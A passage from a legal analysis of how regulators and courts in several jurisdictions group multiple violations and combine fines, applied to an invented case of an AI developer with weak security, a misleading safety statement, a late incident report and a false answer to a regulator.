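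Under the old rule, judges grouped offences mainly by victim. Offences against the same victim belonged together if they formed one act or transaction, or if they served a common criminal objective and amounted to one combined harm. Stealing a car and altering its identification number belonged together, but two shootings at the same officer on different days did not. If an offence had no identifiable victim, the judge considered which interest of society it harmed. Illegal entry and possession of false proof of citizenship were grouped because they harmed closely related interests, while a drug sale and an immigration offence were kept separate.

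A judge also grouped two offences if one of them already increased the sentence for the other. Obstruction of justice was the main example. If a defendant committed fraud and then lied about it in court, the judge raised the level for the fraud by two, or used the level for perjury if that was higher. The Commission accepted that obstruction harms a different interest from the original offence, but it wanted to avoid counting the obstruction twice, once in the sentence for fraud and again in a sentence of its own.

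European and Australian authorities could make the same mistake. The Board's guidelines and the Australian courts both treat a company's cooperation with the regulator as relevant to the size of a fine. If a regulator increases the fine for poor security because the developer lied, and then fines the lie separately, the developer pays twice for the same lie.

Under the replacement rule, judges will largely not have to decide which offences are closely related. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Multiple Counts* (2026), they will instead sort convictions by type of offence. They will combine the amounts involved in offences such as fraud, apply a special adjustment to offences that physically harm individual victims, and calculate the offence level for each of the rest separately. The highest resulting level then applies to the whole case.

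The Commission made the change because users found the old rules confusing and sometimes misapplied them. It estimated that 93% of cases with several convictions would end in the same sentence as before. This suggests that a simple sorting rule can reproduce most results of a complicated test of relatedness. It doesn't mean grouping was pointless, since the Commission designed the new rule to keep most outcomes the same.

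### Four AI violations under three tests

Suppose the regulator in the invented case treats the missing risk assessment and the badly protected server as one violation, weak safeguards. It also discovers that the developer told customers at release that it had assessed the model and secured its weights. The four violations are now weak safeguards, a misleading safety statement, a late incident report and a false answer that obstructed the inquiry. The table shows whether each of the other three would probably belong to the same incident as the weak safeguards.

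| Violation | European Data Protection Board | Australian course of conduct | Former US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading safety statement | Yes, if one decision covered both | Probably not | Depends on who counts as the victim |
| Late incident report | Probably not | No, if courts follow the Clinical Labs case | Depends on which interests count as closely related |
| False answer to the regulator | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

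The misleading statement is the hardest violation to assign to an incident. If managers decided in one meeting to skip the safety work and tell customers it was done, the case resembles Example 1b and would count as one conduct under the Board's criteria. An Australian judge would be more likely to see two wrongs, because endangering hospital patients and deceiving customers are different, even if the motive for both was a quick release.

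Under the former US rule, grouping would depend on how the judge described the harm. The patients and the customers are different victims, but if the judge thought both duties protected public safety, the harm to society would be closely related and the two violations would belong together. The Commission's commentary also supports grouping, since it grouped embezzling from a bank with falsifying the records to hide it.

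The tests differ most clearly on the false answer. The developer gave it after the theft, to a different audience and for a new purpose, so under the Board's criteria it is separate from the original conduct. An Australian judge would probably agree. The former US rule grouped obstruction with the original offence, but it was not necessarily more lenient, because the judge raised the original offence's level instead.

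For a regulator without a settled test, a practical approach is to separate the violations committed before the developer learned of the theft from those committed after. The developer's earlier decisions were about how to build and sell a model, while its later ones were about what to tell the authorities, when it could still have told the truth. The late report and the false answer might form a second group if the developer delayed and lied as part of one plan to hide the missing assessment.

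This line will sometimes be unclear. Australian Clinical Labs knew of the attack in February 2022, and a government agency told it in March that it might have to notify the regulator. According to the judgment, however, the company had wrongly concluded that the hackers had taken no personal data, and it did not accept otherwise until after the data appeared online in June.

### How each side could exploit the boundary

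A test based on a unitary will gives developers a reason to make all their violations look like the result of one decision. A developer could approve a single launch plan that covers the model's security, its public statements and how staff should respond to regulators. If the plan turns out to be unlawful, the developer can cite it as evidence of one conduct. A company whose managers neglected security and then panicked after a theft would have committed separate violations. Yet the first company is arguably more to blame, because it planned what it did.

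noyb raised a similar objection to Example 1b in the Board's draft. It argued that ignoring a person's request for their data is a separate wilful act from collecting the data unlawfully. If authorities link the two, it warned, companies have an incentive to comply with nothing at all rather than with some of the rules. It also thought that social media platforms could create links artificially, since nearly everything they do with data is connected. AI developers could make the same argument, because one model may run a chatbot, a coding tool and a medical service.

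noyb proposed that authorities should look for separate acts and decisions instead. This would make it harder to present a whole business as one conduct, but it would not stop a developer from recording several choices as a single decision. The final guidelines still include the data broker that decides to ignore requests for access. The best protection against artificial links is the Board's requirement that the conduct appear coherent from an objective standpoint, which allows an authority to disregard how the company labelled its decisions.

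Links between pairs of violations can also form a chain. The invented developer's statement to customers is linked to its weak safeguards because both were part of the release, and to its false answer to the regulator because both contain the same lie about the risk assessment. If the developer persuades the regulator to accept both links, all three violations become one incident, although the weak safeguards and the false answer have little in common. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each violation with the main one, rather than with whichever is most similar.

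A developer may also want the regulator to define the violation broadly in an early settlement. noyb feared that if an authority treated a wide range of conduct as one violation, the first fine could protect the company from later ones, even if it carried on as before. noyb called this a "GDPR violation tax".

Regulators can also exploit the boundary by describing conduct narrowly. They could split "releasing an unsafe model" into three violations: failing to test the model, failing to restrict access and failing to monitor the server. A regulator could also open separate inquiries into the theft and the late report, so that no single decision deals with how they are connected. One stated purpose of the old American rule was to reduce the effect of such choices by prosecutors. A developer that objects can ask a court to group the violations, as Yazaki did. In a settlement like the one with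 Australian Clinical Labs, a judge may still have to approve the penalty, but neither side has a reason to dispute the grouping.

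## Ways of turning several fines into one total

Once an authority has decided which violations belong together, it has to combine the fines into a single total. Courts and regulators do this in different ways, but one formula covers most of them.

### One formula for most methods

Arrange the fines from largest to smallest and call them f1, f2, f3 and so on. The authority multiplies each fine by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

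T = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3 + …

T is the total the company pays. A weight of 1 means the company pays that fine in full, and a weight of 0 means the violation adds nothing to the total.

If a company faces three fines of €60 million, €40 million and €20 million, stacking gives each fine a weight of 1, and the company pays €120 million. Absorption gives the largest fine a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, so the company pays €60 million. A declining discount produces a total between these two. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the company pays 60 + 20 + 5, or €85 million.

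With declining weights, the total depends on the order of the fines. If the authority applied the same weights starting with the smallest fine, the total would be €55 million, less than the fine for the gravest violation alone.

An authority can also reduce the total by multiplying every fine by the same weight. A weight of 0.7 produces €84 million, almost the same as the declining discount. But this method can leave a company better off for having broken another rule. A developer that owes €60 million for one violation would owe only €45.5 million after committing a second violation with a €5 million fine, because the 30% reduction would now apply to both. An authority that uses this method therefore needs to keep the total from falling below the largest single fine.

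With only three fines, several of these methods look much more alike than they are. The last column of the table therefore applies each method to the 17,000 actions in the July attack on Hugging Face, with a fine of $2,500 for each action.

| Method | Weights | Fines of 60, 40 and 20 | 17,000 fines of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 1 for every fine | 120 | $42.5 million |
| Scaling down by 30% | 0.7 for every fine | 84 | $29.8 million |
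| Flat discount after the first fine | 1, then 1/4 for every other fine | 75 | $10.6 million |
| Slow decline | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 86.7 | About $25,800 |
| Halving | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | 85 | Just under $5,000 |
| Absorption | 1, then 0 | 60 | $2,500 |

The slow decline and halving give nearly the same total for three fines, but with 17,000 fines the slow decline's total is five times as large. Under halving, the total stays below twice the largest fine, however many violations there are. This protects a company against an inflated count, but it also means that violations after the first few add almost nothing to the total. Anyone choosing weights should try them on a case with thousands of violations as well as on one with three.

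### Several fines in English courts

Under the guideline that the Sentencing Council adopted in 2023, English criminal courts set a fine for each offence based on its seriousness and the offender's finances. They then add the fines up and consider whether the sum is just and proportionate. They look for a lower total only if it is not. For consecutive prison terms, by contrast, the guideline treats some reduction as normal.

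If the sum is too high, the court's next step depends on how the offences are connected. If they arose from the same incident or repeat the same kind of wrong, the court will often find it appropriate to impose one fine for the most serious offence and no separate penalty for the rest. If they arose from different incidents, the court will often keep a separate fine for each and can reduce them all proportionately.

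Imposing a single fine for the gravest offence is similar to absorption, but the fine can be much higher because it has to reflect all of the offending. Suppose a court sets fines of £60,000, £40,000 and £20,000 for three offences in one incident and finds the £120,000 total excessive. It could impose £85,000 for the gravest offence and nothing for the other two. If the offences came from three different incidents, it could instead cut each fine by 30%, to £42,000, £28,000 and £14,000, for a total of £84,000.

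The company pays almost the same either way, but the single fine cannot exceed the maximum penalty for the most serious offence. If that maximum were £70,000, a fine of £85,000 would be unlawful, and the court would presumably have to impose separate fines instead.

In *Exploring sentencers’ views of the Sentencing Council’s Totality guideline*, Brewer and Cardale (2021) surveyed 130 judges and magistrates and interviewed ten of them. One magistrate wanted advice on cases where the combined fine exceeds the maximum for the most serious offence, but a fine held at that maximum "does not feel just and proportionate". Another said the guidance could lead to fines that offenders could not afford, even after an adjustment for totality. Others found the guideline’s section on fines particularly useful.

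The respondents had volunteered, and the researchers treated the results as indicative only. Of the respondents, 76% agreed with the guideline's general principles, but only 48% fully agreed that these principles gave practical help. A Court of Appeal judge suggested more "mathematical" guidance on reductions for similar offences committed over a period of time, but accepted that it would sometimes produce "a ridiculous sentence".

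A court deciding which offences deserve no separate penalty also has to compare them with each other. The Justices' Legal Advisers and Court Officers' Service argued in its response to the Council's consultation that careless driving may seem minor beside a serious assault, but not beside a defective windscreen wiper. A regulator could reason the same way about a late incident report, which adds little to a case about a hospital shutdown but might be the main violation in a case where nobody was harmed.

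### German criminal and regulatory law

German law has two quite different methods. For crimes, a judge punishing several separate acts combines the penalties into one. Section 54 of the German Criminal Code, reproduced in CJAD's *Joint sentence following multiple convictions*, requires the judge to increase the most severe individual sentence but keep the total below the sum of all of them. For fines of 60, 40 and 20, the total must therefore be more than 60 and less than 120. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in BGH (2023) that judges combine criminal fines into an aggregate fine, just as they combine prison terms.

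If a single act breaks several criminal laws, the judge uses the law with the most severe penalty, according to CJAD's *Multiplicity of criminal offences*. This rule is close to absorption.

Switzerland has a similar rule for separate acts. Under Article 49 of its criminal code (droit-bilingue.ch, *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*), the court increases the penalty for the most serious offence, but cannot exceed that offence's maximum by more than half.

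German law on administrative offences has no middle way between imposing one fine and adding up several. A single act that breaks several provisions leads to only one fine, as Bavarian guidance on cannabis offences published by Gesetze Bayern explains. If an offender has incurred several fines, the authority sets each separately under section 20 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (Lexmea's *OWiG Gesetz über Ordnungswidrigkeiten*). A finding of separate acts therefore raises the total from one fine to the full sum, so a company has a strong reason to contest it.

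The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a company in BGH (2024). The managing director of an amusement arcade company had falsified the printed records of its slot machines' takings. The company's tax returns for 2015 to 2020 then understated its income, and it underpaid its tax by about €733,000. The trial court found 17 cases of tax evasion. It gave the director one combined prison sentence of two years and four months but fined the company €2,000 for each case, or €34,000 in total.

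The BGH held that each legally separate act by a manager requires its own fine against the company, because under the Act the company's fine depends on what the manager did, not on how the court punishes the manager. It rejected some legal scholars' argument that a company should receive only one fine when its manager receives only one combined sentence.

The company still benefited from the appeal, because the judges found that the trial court had counted the acts wrongly. An unsuspecting tax adviser had filed the returns, so the trial court should have counted how many times the director himself had contributed to the fraud. That made six acts instead of 17. The judges sent the case back for a new decision, but at €2,000 per act the company would owe €12,000. The recount would reduce the total by about 65%, although the law allowed no discount for committing several acts.

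Small fines like these hardly test the rule. *Zur Kumulation von Unternehmensgeldbußen* (Schelzke, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on the decision, warns that strict stacking could violate the German constitution if the acts are connected and the fines are very high. The constitution requires a punishment to be proportionate to the gravity of the act and the offender's fault. Schelzke notes that the danger is growing because lawmakers increasingly base maximum fines on turnover, as the EU has done in the AI Act.

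Schelzke discusses three ways of avoiding a disproportionate total. The authority could use its discretion to drop some of the proceedings, so that those violations add nothing to the total. It could take the other fines into account when setting each one, so that each is smaller before they are added up. Or a court could borrow the method for combining criminal penalties. Schelzke doubts that a court could do this, because judges may fill only unintended gaps in a statute, and the legislature deliberately chose separate fines. An authority can already use the first two ways, so German regulatory law can produce discounts even though it prescribes adding the fines together.

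Schelzke explains that German law also allows only one fine against a company if its managers committed one continuing breach of their duty to supervise. An AI developer might therefore be fined once if its managers failed to supervise security for a whole year, but six times if they personally approved six unsafe releases.

### The American method

*Sentencing Multiple- Versus Single-Offence Cases* (Dhami, 2021) uses the 2018 edition of the US federal guidelines to describe two ways federal judges have combined offences. If the offences involved amounts that could be added together, such as stolen money or quantities of drugs, the judge set one sentence for the total. If the harms were of different kinds, the judge raised the offence level for the most serious offence on a diminishing scale to reflect the others.

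Adding up the amounts of harm does not fit the formula, because the judge does this before setting any penalty. This method would suit a data breach affecting many people better than a case that combines weak security with a false answer to a regulator. The diminishing scale resembles the declining weights, but the judge applies it to offence levels rather than directly to prison terms or fines.

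Since the rule changed in November 2026, the American method has been close to absorption for offences of different kinds, unless they physically harm individual victims.

### What reductions look like in practice

If judges made only modest reductions, offenders with several convictions should receive clearly heavier total sentences than offenders with one. Few studies have tested whether they do, although cases with several offences are common. The Sentencing Council estimated that in 2019 about 60% of adults sentenced in the Crown Court, which handles the more serious cases in England and Wales, had committed two or more offences. In magistrates' courts the figure was about 16%.

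Dhami, a psychologist, tried to measure the effect with a survey that Crown Court judges completed between January and March 2015. In 3,187 of the cases she selected, judges had recorded whether they were sentencing one offence or several, and the two groups were almost equal in size. For each of seven types of offence, including assault, burglary, robbery and fraud, she compared cases with one offence to cases with several. She adjusted for the offender's age and gender, aggravating and mitigating factors, any reduction for a guilty plea and, where the data allowed, the seriousness of the offence.

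Possessing drugs with intent to supply was the only one of the seven offence types for which offenders with several offences were significantly more likely to go to prison than those with one. Their odds were about twice as high. Among offenders sent to prison, those with several offences were significantly more likely to receive a long sentence only for robbery, where their odds of getting more than three years were about 2.5 times as high. Dhami concluded that judges who apply the totality principle may be letting some offenders off lightly.

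She suggested three explanations. Judges might count personal mitigation, such as remorse or previous good character, both when they set the sentence for each offence and when they consider the total. They might also give mitigation too much weight compared with aggravating factors. Or they might reduce consecutive sentences too much and increase concurrent ones too little. The Council thought the concern about mitigation came partly from a misreading, because the "factors personal to the offender" in the 2012 guideline included aggravating ones. It still added the word "aggravating" to the revised text.

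The study's main weakness, as the Council pointed out, is that it covers only the sentence for the principal offence. If a judge imposes consecutive terms of six, four and two years, the data include only the six-year term. So for consecutive sentences, one would expect Dhami's result from judges who follow the guideline.

Dhami's finding is more troubling for concurrent sentences, because the judge is supposed to increase the principal sentence to reflect the other offences. She argued that most of the sentences were probably concurrent, since offences in the same case are usually closely connected, but she had no data to check this.

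The data also let Dhami compare sentence lengths only in two broad bands, so an increase from four years to six for a robbery would not have shown up. For three of the seven offence types, including drug supply, the data contained no measure of seriousness. A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, particularly in small samples such as the 204 shoplifting cases.

The Attorney General's Office gave Dhami some support during the consultation. In its experience, judges often chose the right starting point for the main offence but failed to increase it for the others, and it cited sentences that the Court of Appeal had increased. Those examples show that the error happens but not how often, because the Office had picked out cases where the sentence looked too low.

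Dhami studied only prison sentences, not fines. The study still shows that a regulator would have to publish every individual fine, the total, and the reasons for the difference before anyone could check its discounts.

### Whether "just and proportionate" needs a definition

Dhami asked for a definition in one of the 26 responses to the Sentencing Council's consultation, which ran from October 2022 to January 2023. She thought the Council was asking judges to use their own judgement to check their own judgement, and she wanted an objective test that others could use to review a sentence.

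The Sentencing Academy wrote that the Council's guidelines explain what is proportionate for a single offence, but that neither they nor the Court of Appeal's judgments explain what a court should do once it stops simply adding sentences together. A court will often identify the most serious offence and add a modest increase for the others, but nobody has explained how to calculate that increase. English courts therefore know that the later weights in the formula should usually lie between 0 and 1, but they know very little else about how to set them.

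As a partial answer, the legal scholar Rory Kelly proposed that judges consider whether the offences have distinct or overlapping elements of harm and culpability. If an attacker beats someone badly and breaks their watch, a judge might count the risk of injury in both the sentence for the assault and the sentence for the damaged watch. Removing the duplicate gives the judge a reason for a specific reduction.

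A regulator could subtract any overlap between the fines before adding them up. Suppose it sets €60 million for weak security, €40 million for a missing risk assessment and €20 million for a late report. If €25 million of the second fine reflects the same harm to patients as the first, the regulator can subtract that amount and reach a total of €95 million. The second fine then has a weight of 0.375 (€15 million out of €40 million), which the regulator can justify by the overlap. It still has to judge how much of each fine reflects the shared harm, and whether the company deserves a further discount after the subtraction.

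The Council replied that there "can be no precise mathematical formula". It said that cases combine related and unrelated offences of varying seriousness in too many ways, and that even an informal rule would cause problems because the number of charges for the same conduct can depend on the prosecutor.

The objection that the total depends on the number of charges is a good argument against some formulas but not all. Under stacking, or with a fixed percentage off the sum, a prosecutor who doubles the number of equal charges doubles the total. Under halving, going from four equal charges to eight raises the total by only about 6%. Leaving the decision to the judge does not solve the problem, because a judge who starts by adding up the individual fines starts from a larger sum when there are more charges.

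The variety of cases is a stronger objection, because the Council's guideline has to work for murderers, burglars and uninsured drivers, and for prison terms as well as fines. An AI regulator enforces far fewer duties and mostly imposes one kind of penalty on one kind of offender, so it could publish a set of weights as a starting point and give reasons when it departs from them.

The Crown Prosecution Service suggested a smaller change, asking whether judges should state in court what sentence each offence would have received by itself and how far they had adjusted it. Parliament's Justice Committee agreed, but the Council declined to require this in every case, reasoning that working out a separate sentence for each offence would sometimes be artificial and overcomplicated. That objection is harder to accept when an authority has just set four fines, because it already has the figures it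 would need to publish, though the objection may hold for a long list of assaults on the same victim.

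## Legal ceilings on the combined fine

After an authority weights and adds up its fines, a legal ceiling may require it to reduce the total. A ceiling on each violation does little to limit the total when one incident can involve many violations, as in the earlier example of 80 unsafe tests under California's SB 53. EU privacy law has an additional ceiling that covers several linked violations together. The EU AI Act has no such rule, and its wording leaves the highest possible total for a model provider unclear.

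### The shared ceiling in EU privacy law

The GDPR sorts violations into two tiers. For less serious violations, such as failing to report a data breach, the maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of the company's annual turnover. For more serious ones, such as failing to tell people how the company uses their data, it is €20 million or 4%. In both tiers, the higher of the two figures applies.

Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, if a company breaks several rules through the same or linked uses of personal data, the total fine may not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". This phrase could mean either the fine the authority sets for the gravest violation or the maximum the legislature sets for that violation's tier.

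Suppose an authority sets fines of €60 million, €40 million and €20 million for three linked violations, and the legal maximum for the gravest is €100 million. If the "amount specified" is the authority's own fine for the gravest violation, the company pays €60 million, and the other two violations add nothing. If it is the legal maximum, the company pays €100 million, while a larger company with a legal maximum of €800 million would pay the full €120 million.

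In the earlier notation, if the limit is the authority's own figure, the result is absorption, because the total T cannot exceed f1, the largest individual fine. If the limit is the legal maximum M, the authority can choose any weights that keep T at or below M.

### The WhatsApp dispute

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the European Data Protection Board disagreed about this phrase in a case against WhatsApp. In December 2018, the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. Some of these people had never used the service, but WhatsApp had processed their phone numbers because the numbers were in a user's contacts.

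The DPC's draft decision found that WhatsApp had violated three articles of the GDPR. WhatsApp had given users only 59% of the required information and non-users none. The DPC calculated a fine for each violation but proposed imposing only the one for the gravest, the failure to inform non-users. It proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, according to the EDPB's ruling on the dispute, *Décision contraignante n° 01/2021* (2021).

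The DPC had to consult the other national authorities concerned, and the German, French and Portuguese authorities objected to its method. The French authority complained that the DPC would penalise only one of three breaches. The German authority feared that other companies would demand the same treatment.

The DPC replied that it would still formally find all three violations. It also pointed out that an authority could raise a fine that was too low to deter, or add other measures such as a ban on processing data. WhatsApp agreed with the DPC and argued that the objectors' interpretation contradicted the literal meaning of the text.

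The power to raise a low fine does not really solve the problem with the Irish position. If the DPC raised the fine for the gravest violation because WhatsApp had also committed two others, it would be counting those violations after all, without showing how much they added. If it ignored them when raising the fine, WhatsApp would still pay nothing for them.

The Board rejected the DPC's interpretation in July 2021. It objected that under that interpretation, "it would not matter if a controller committed one or numerous infringements". In its view, the "amount specified" is the legal maximum for the gravest violation, and an authority must take the other violations into account when it sets a fine below that maximum.

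The Board relied partly on the words "total amount", which it thought implied that the other violations should count. This argument is not conclusive, because the DPC could also have calculated several amounts and then capped their total at the largest. The argument from purpose is stronger. The GDPR requires fines to be effective and dissuasive, and a company that has already committed one serious violation has less reason to avoid others if they don't increase its fine.

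According to the DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021), the Board told the DPC to reassess and increase the fine based on several factors, and the DPC then imposed €225 million. That was 4.5 times the top of the range it had originally proposed and 7.5 times the bottom.

The new reading of Article 83(3) may not explain the whole increase. The Board had also made its own findings about which rules WhatsApp had broken, and several authorities had complained that the original fine was too small for a group of Facebook's size. The German authority wanted a fine worth at least several per cent of the group's annual profit.

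WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case as inadmissible in December 2022. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back for a decision on the merits, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026) explains. If WhatsApp wins, the meaning of Article 83(3) could be unsettled again.

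For now, national authorities have the Board's guidelines on calculating fines, which repeat its reading. In its comments on the 2022 draft, noyb misread the guidelines to mean that an authority would impose only the highest fine for linked violations, a position the Board had rejected a year earlier in the WhatsApp decision.

### When a shared ceiling lowers the total

On the Board's reading, the ceiling affects the total only if the individual fines are large compared with the legal maximum. According to noyb, the draft guidelines suggested starting amounts of up to 10% of the maximum for violations of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. Authorities then adjust these amounts for the company's size and other circumstances.

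Before those adjustments, five linked violations of medium seriousness could reach the ceiling but not exceed it. Two highly serious violations, at 60% of the maximum each, could exceed it. The rule therefore mainly helps companies with several highly serious violations or many lesser ones.

If the invented developer's four violations came under the more serious tier of the GDPR, the maximum fine for the gravest would be €800 million, or 4% of its turnover. Four fines of €10 million would total €40 million, which is 5% of that maximum, so the authority could impose all four even if it considered the violations linked. Under the DPC's method, the developer would have paid €10 million.

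The outcome of the dispute therefore determined whether Article 83(3) gives companies a routine discount or only protects them against extreme totals. On the Board's reading, a large company that wants to pay less than the sum of its fines usually has to persuade the authority to reduce them for some other reason.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, applied Article 83(3) when it fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) found five violations and sorted them as follows.

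| Violation | Treatment | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that OpenAI had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT | Linked | €9 million for all three linked violations |
| Inadequate information for users and non-users about how it used their data | Linked | Included above |
| No system for checking users' ages | Linked | Included above |
| Failure to report a data breach to the Garante | Separate | €320,000 |
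| Failure to carry out properly an information campaign that the Garante had ordered | Separate | €5.68 million |

The Garante followed the Board's guidelines and concluded that the first three violations formed one coherent conduct, but it mostly repeated the Board's test without explaining how each part fitted the facts. It considered the inadequate information the most serious of the three, so the 4% tier set their combined ceiling.

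OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about €948 million, which puts that ceiling at about €38 million. The €9 million fine was less than a quarter of that. The full €15 million was also below the ceiling, so the Garante could lawfully have imposed the same total by treating all five violations as linked.

Grouping might still have lowered the fine, but the Garante gave only one figure, €9 million, for the three linked violations and did not say what the fine for each would have been separately. Nobody outside the regulator can tell whether that figure includes a large discount or none.

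The two separate fines are easier to interpret. The data breach came from a bug in an open-source software library and potentially affected 440 users in Italy. OpenAI acted quickly to fix the bug and notified a regulator, though the wrong one. The Garante rated this violation as low in seriousness.

The Italian regulator rated the seriousness of the failure over the information campaign as high, because it had made the campaign a condition for lifting its temporary restrictions on ChatGPT in Italy. The fine for that failure was almost 18 times the one for the unreported breach. This suggests that disobeying a regulator can account for one of the larger parts of a combined fine, at least when the regulator treats it as separate conduct.

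Italian law also allowed OpenAI to settle the case by paying half of the total within 60 days. A settlement would have cost €7.5 million, less than the Garante had set for the three linked violations alone.

OpenAI instead challenged the decision in court, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lacked the power to make it. When a company with an establishment in the EU uses data across EU borders, the authority in that establishment's country normally takes the lead. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

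The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date. It had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction, partly because it is often unclear whether a violation is complete or continuing, and partly because the distinction could split a case with several violations among different authorities.

OpenAI had also objected to the amount of the fine, but the judge did not need to consider that. The decision shows how one regulator combined fines for an AI product, although no court has confirmed that it did so correctly.

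### No shared ceiling in Article 99

*Article 99* of the AI Act sets a maximum fine for each of its three tiers but has no counterpart to Article 83(3) of the GDPR, so the maximums may add up.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion uses a prohibited AI practice, breaks its duties as the provider of a high-risk system, and gives a national authority misleading information. The maximum fines are €1.4 billion, €600 million and €200 million, or €2.2 billion in total. If the AI Act contained the GDPR's rule and the authority considered all three violations linked, the ceiling would be €1.4 billion.

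The Act's wording gives some support to adding up the maximums. For small and medium-sized firms, it limits "each fine" to the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, which suggests that an authority can impose several fines, each with its own limit. But "each fine" could also mean the fine in each of the three tiers, which would leave open whether an authority can impose several fines within one tier.

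The legislators also considered overlapping punishment. They told authorities to take account of certain fines that other authorities had already imposed, but wrote no rule for several fines within a single decision. Since the GDPR already had such a rule, a regulator could argue that they left it out on purpose.

The European Data Protection Board reasons similarly about violations that are not linked. It concludes that the total fine for them may exceed the maximum for the gravest violation, because Article 83(3) does not apply to them. Applied to the AI Act, this reasoning would leave linked violations without a shared ceiling too.

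A company's best reply may come from national law, because Article 99 leaves the rules on penalties largely to the member states, which have their own traditions for combining fines. Unless the AI Act overrides these national rules, the maximum fine for an incident that counts as a single act could be lower in Germany, where it leads to only one fine, than in a country whose authorities add up the fines for each provision.

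### Three ways to read Article 101

The largest uncertainty concerns providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 101, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may impose "fines not exceeding 3 %" of a provider's annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The article lists four grounds for a fine. Ground (a) covers infringements of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation". The other three cover failures to cooperate with the Commission, such as supplying misleading information under ground (b).

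The 3% limit could apply to the whole decision, to each of these grounds, or to each violation. In the invented case, the missing risk assessment, the poor security and the late report fall under ground (a), and the false answer to the regulator falls under ground (b). The table shows the highest lawful total for the invented developer. It also shows what a smaller developer with a turnover of €400 million would pay if the Commission set a fine of €10 million for each of the same four violations.

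| What the 3% covers | Highest total, turnover of €20 billion | Four fines of €10 million, turnover of €400 million |
|---|---|---|
| The whole decision | €600 million | €15 million |
| Each ground | €1.2 billion | €25 million |
| Each violation | €2.4 billion | €40 million |

For the large developer, the choice makes no difference at this level of fines, because €40 million is far below the lowest ceiling. It would matter only if the Commission wanted to impose fines of hundreds of millions of euros. For the smaller developer, 3% of turnover is €12 million, so the fixed sum of €15 million applies and the choice determines what it pays.

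The consequences are harshest for very small providers. Article 101 has no equivalent of Article 99's rule that smaller firms face the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million has a ceiling of €15 million under Article 101. If that ceiling applied to each violation, four violations could cost it up to €60 million, six times its turnover. The Commission would still have to keep the fine proportionate, so a fine that large would be unlikely.

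The plural "fines" is weak evidence for a separate limit on each violation, because the sentence is about "providers" in general, and several providers would naturally receive several fines. A better argument for separate limits is that the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of "the infringement" when it sets the amount, which suggests that it assesses one infringement at a time.

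A developer could point to other wording in Article 101, which allows the Court of Justice to review decisions "fixing a fine". That phrase is easier to reconcile with one fine for each decision. The developer could also offer a reason why Article 101 lacks the GDPR's rule. The GDPR has two tiers of fines, so legislators had to decide which maximum applies when a company breaks rules from both. Article 101 has a single maximum, so legislators may not have thought such a rule necessary.

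The best reading is probably that the limit applies to each ground separately. Ground (a) refers to "provisions" in the plural, so a provider that breaks three safety rules still fits within one ground. This reading also avoids an awkward result. If the limit covered the whole decision, a provider already facing the full 3% for a safety failure could mislead the Commission without increasing its maximum fine. But the grounds could also be just reasons for imposing one fine, so the point remains open.

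Without a rule against splitting cases, the Commission could also easily avoid a limit on the whole decision. It could issue one decision on the poor security and another on the false answer, each with its own 3% limit.

The Court of Justice may never have to choose between the three readings of what the 3% covers, because it has the power to reduce fines and could lower a total that it considered disproportionate.

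### The Commission's procedural rules

The European Commission adopted procedural rules for these cases in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers how the Commission evaluates models, opens and closes proceedings, hears the provider and gives it access to the file, but not how it counts violations or combines fines.

The regulation mentions "continuing or repeated conduct" only in its rules on time limits. The Commission normally has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing or repeated, the five years start when the conduct ends. Certain steps in an investigation, such as a request for information, restart the period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

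This rule could lead both sides to take inconsistent positions. Suppose a provider runs 80 unsafe tests between August 2026 and August 2029. If the tests are repeated conduct, the Commission has until August 2034 to fine the provider for all of them. If they are unconnected, it has until August 2031 to fine the provider for the earliest test, unless it has taken a step that restarts the period.

The Commission would therefore prefer to treat the tests as connected for the time limit and as 80 separate violations for the ceiling. The provider would prefer the opposite. The Commission's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because separate violations can still form a repeated pattern. But if the Commission relies on the connection to fine the provider for old tests, it should have to explain why the same connection does not justify a lower total.

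The regulation also limits the provider's written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings to 50 pages, not counting annexes. In a case with many violations, the provider has to use those pages to dispute the facts, the number of violations and how they are grouped, which will be difficult if the Commission has not explained how it intends to combine the fines.

The Commission could still publish a method in separate guidelines, but it may not do so soon. noyb noted that the Commission imposed fines in competition cases for more than 20 years before adopting its first guidelines on calculating them.

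### Limits beyond the fining rules

If a statute does not cap the total fine, a company can still rely on broader legal principles. The European Data Protection Board accepts that separate fines for unlinked violations must comply with the general principle of proportionality. In the United States, a company sued under SB 53 could cite the constitutional right to due process, as the California Court of Appeal did in *Olson*.

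These principles limit fines on a different basis from the statutory ceilings. A ceiling based on turnover ties the fine to the company's size. The court in *Olson* considered the advertiser's actual or possible gain, while under the German constitution the limit depends on the gravity of the act and the offender's fault.

A fine can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion were fined €300 million for a harmless reporting delay, the fine would be only half of the 3% maximum, but out of proportion to the gravity of the delay and to anything the developer gained from it. If a small developer caused grave harm, the ceiling could be too low for the Commission to impose a fine that matched the harm.

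## The final check on the total when the offender is a company

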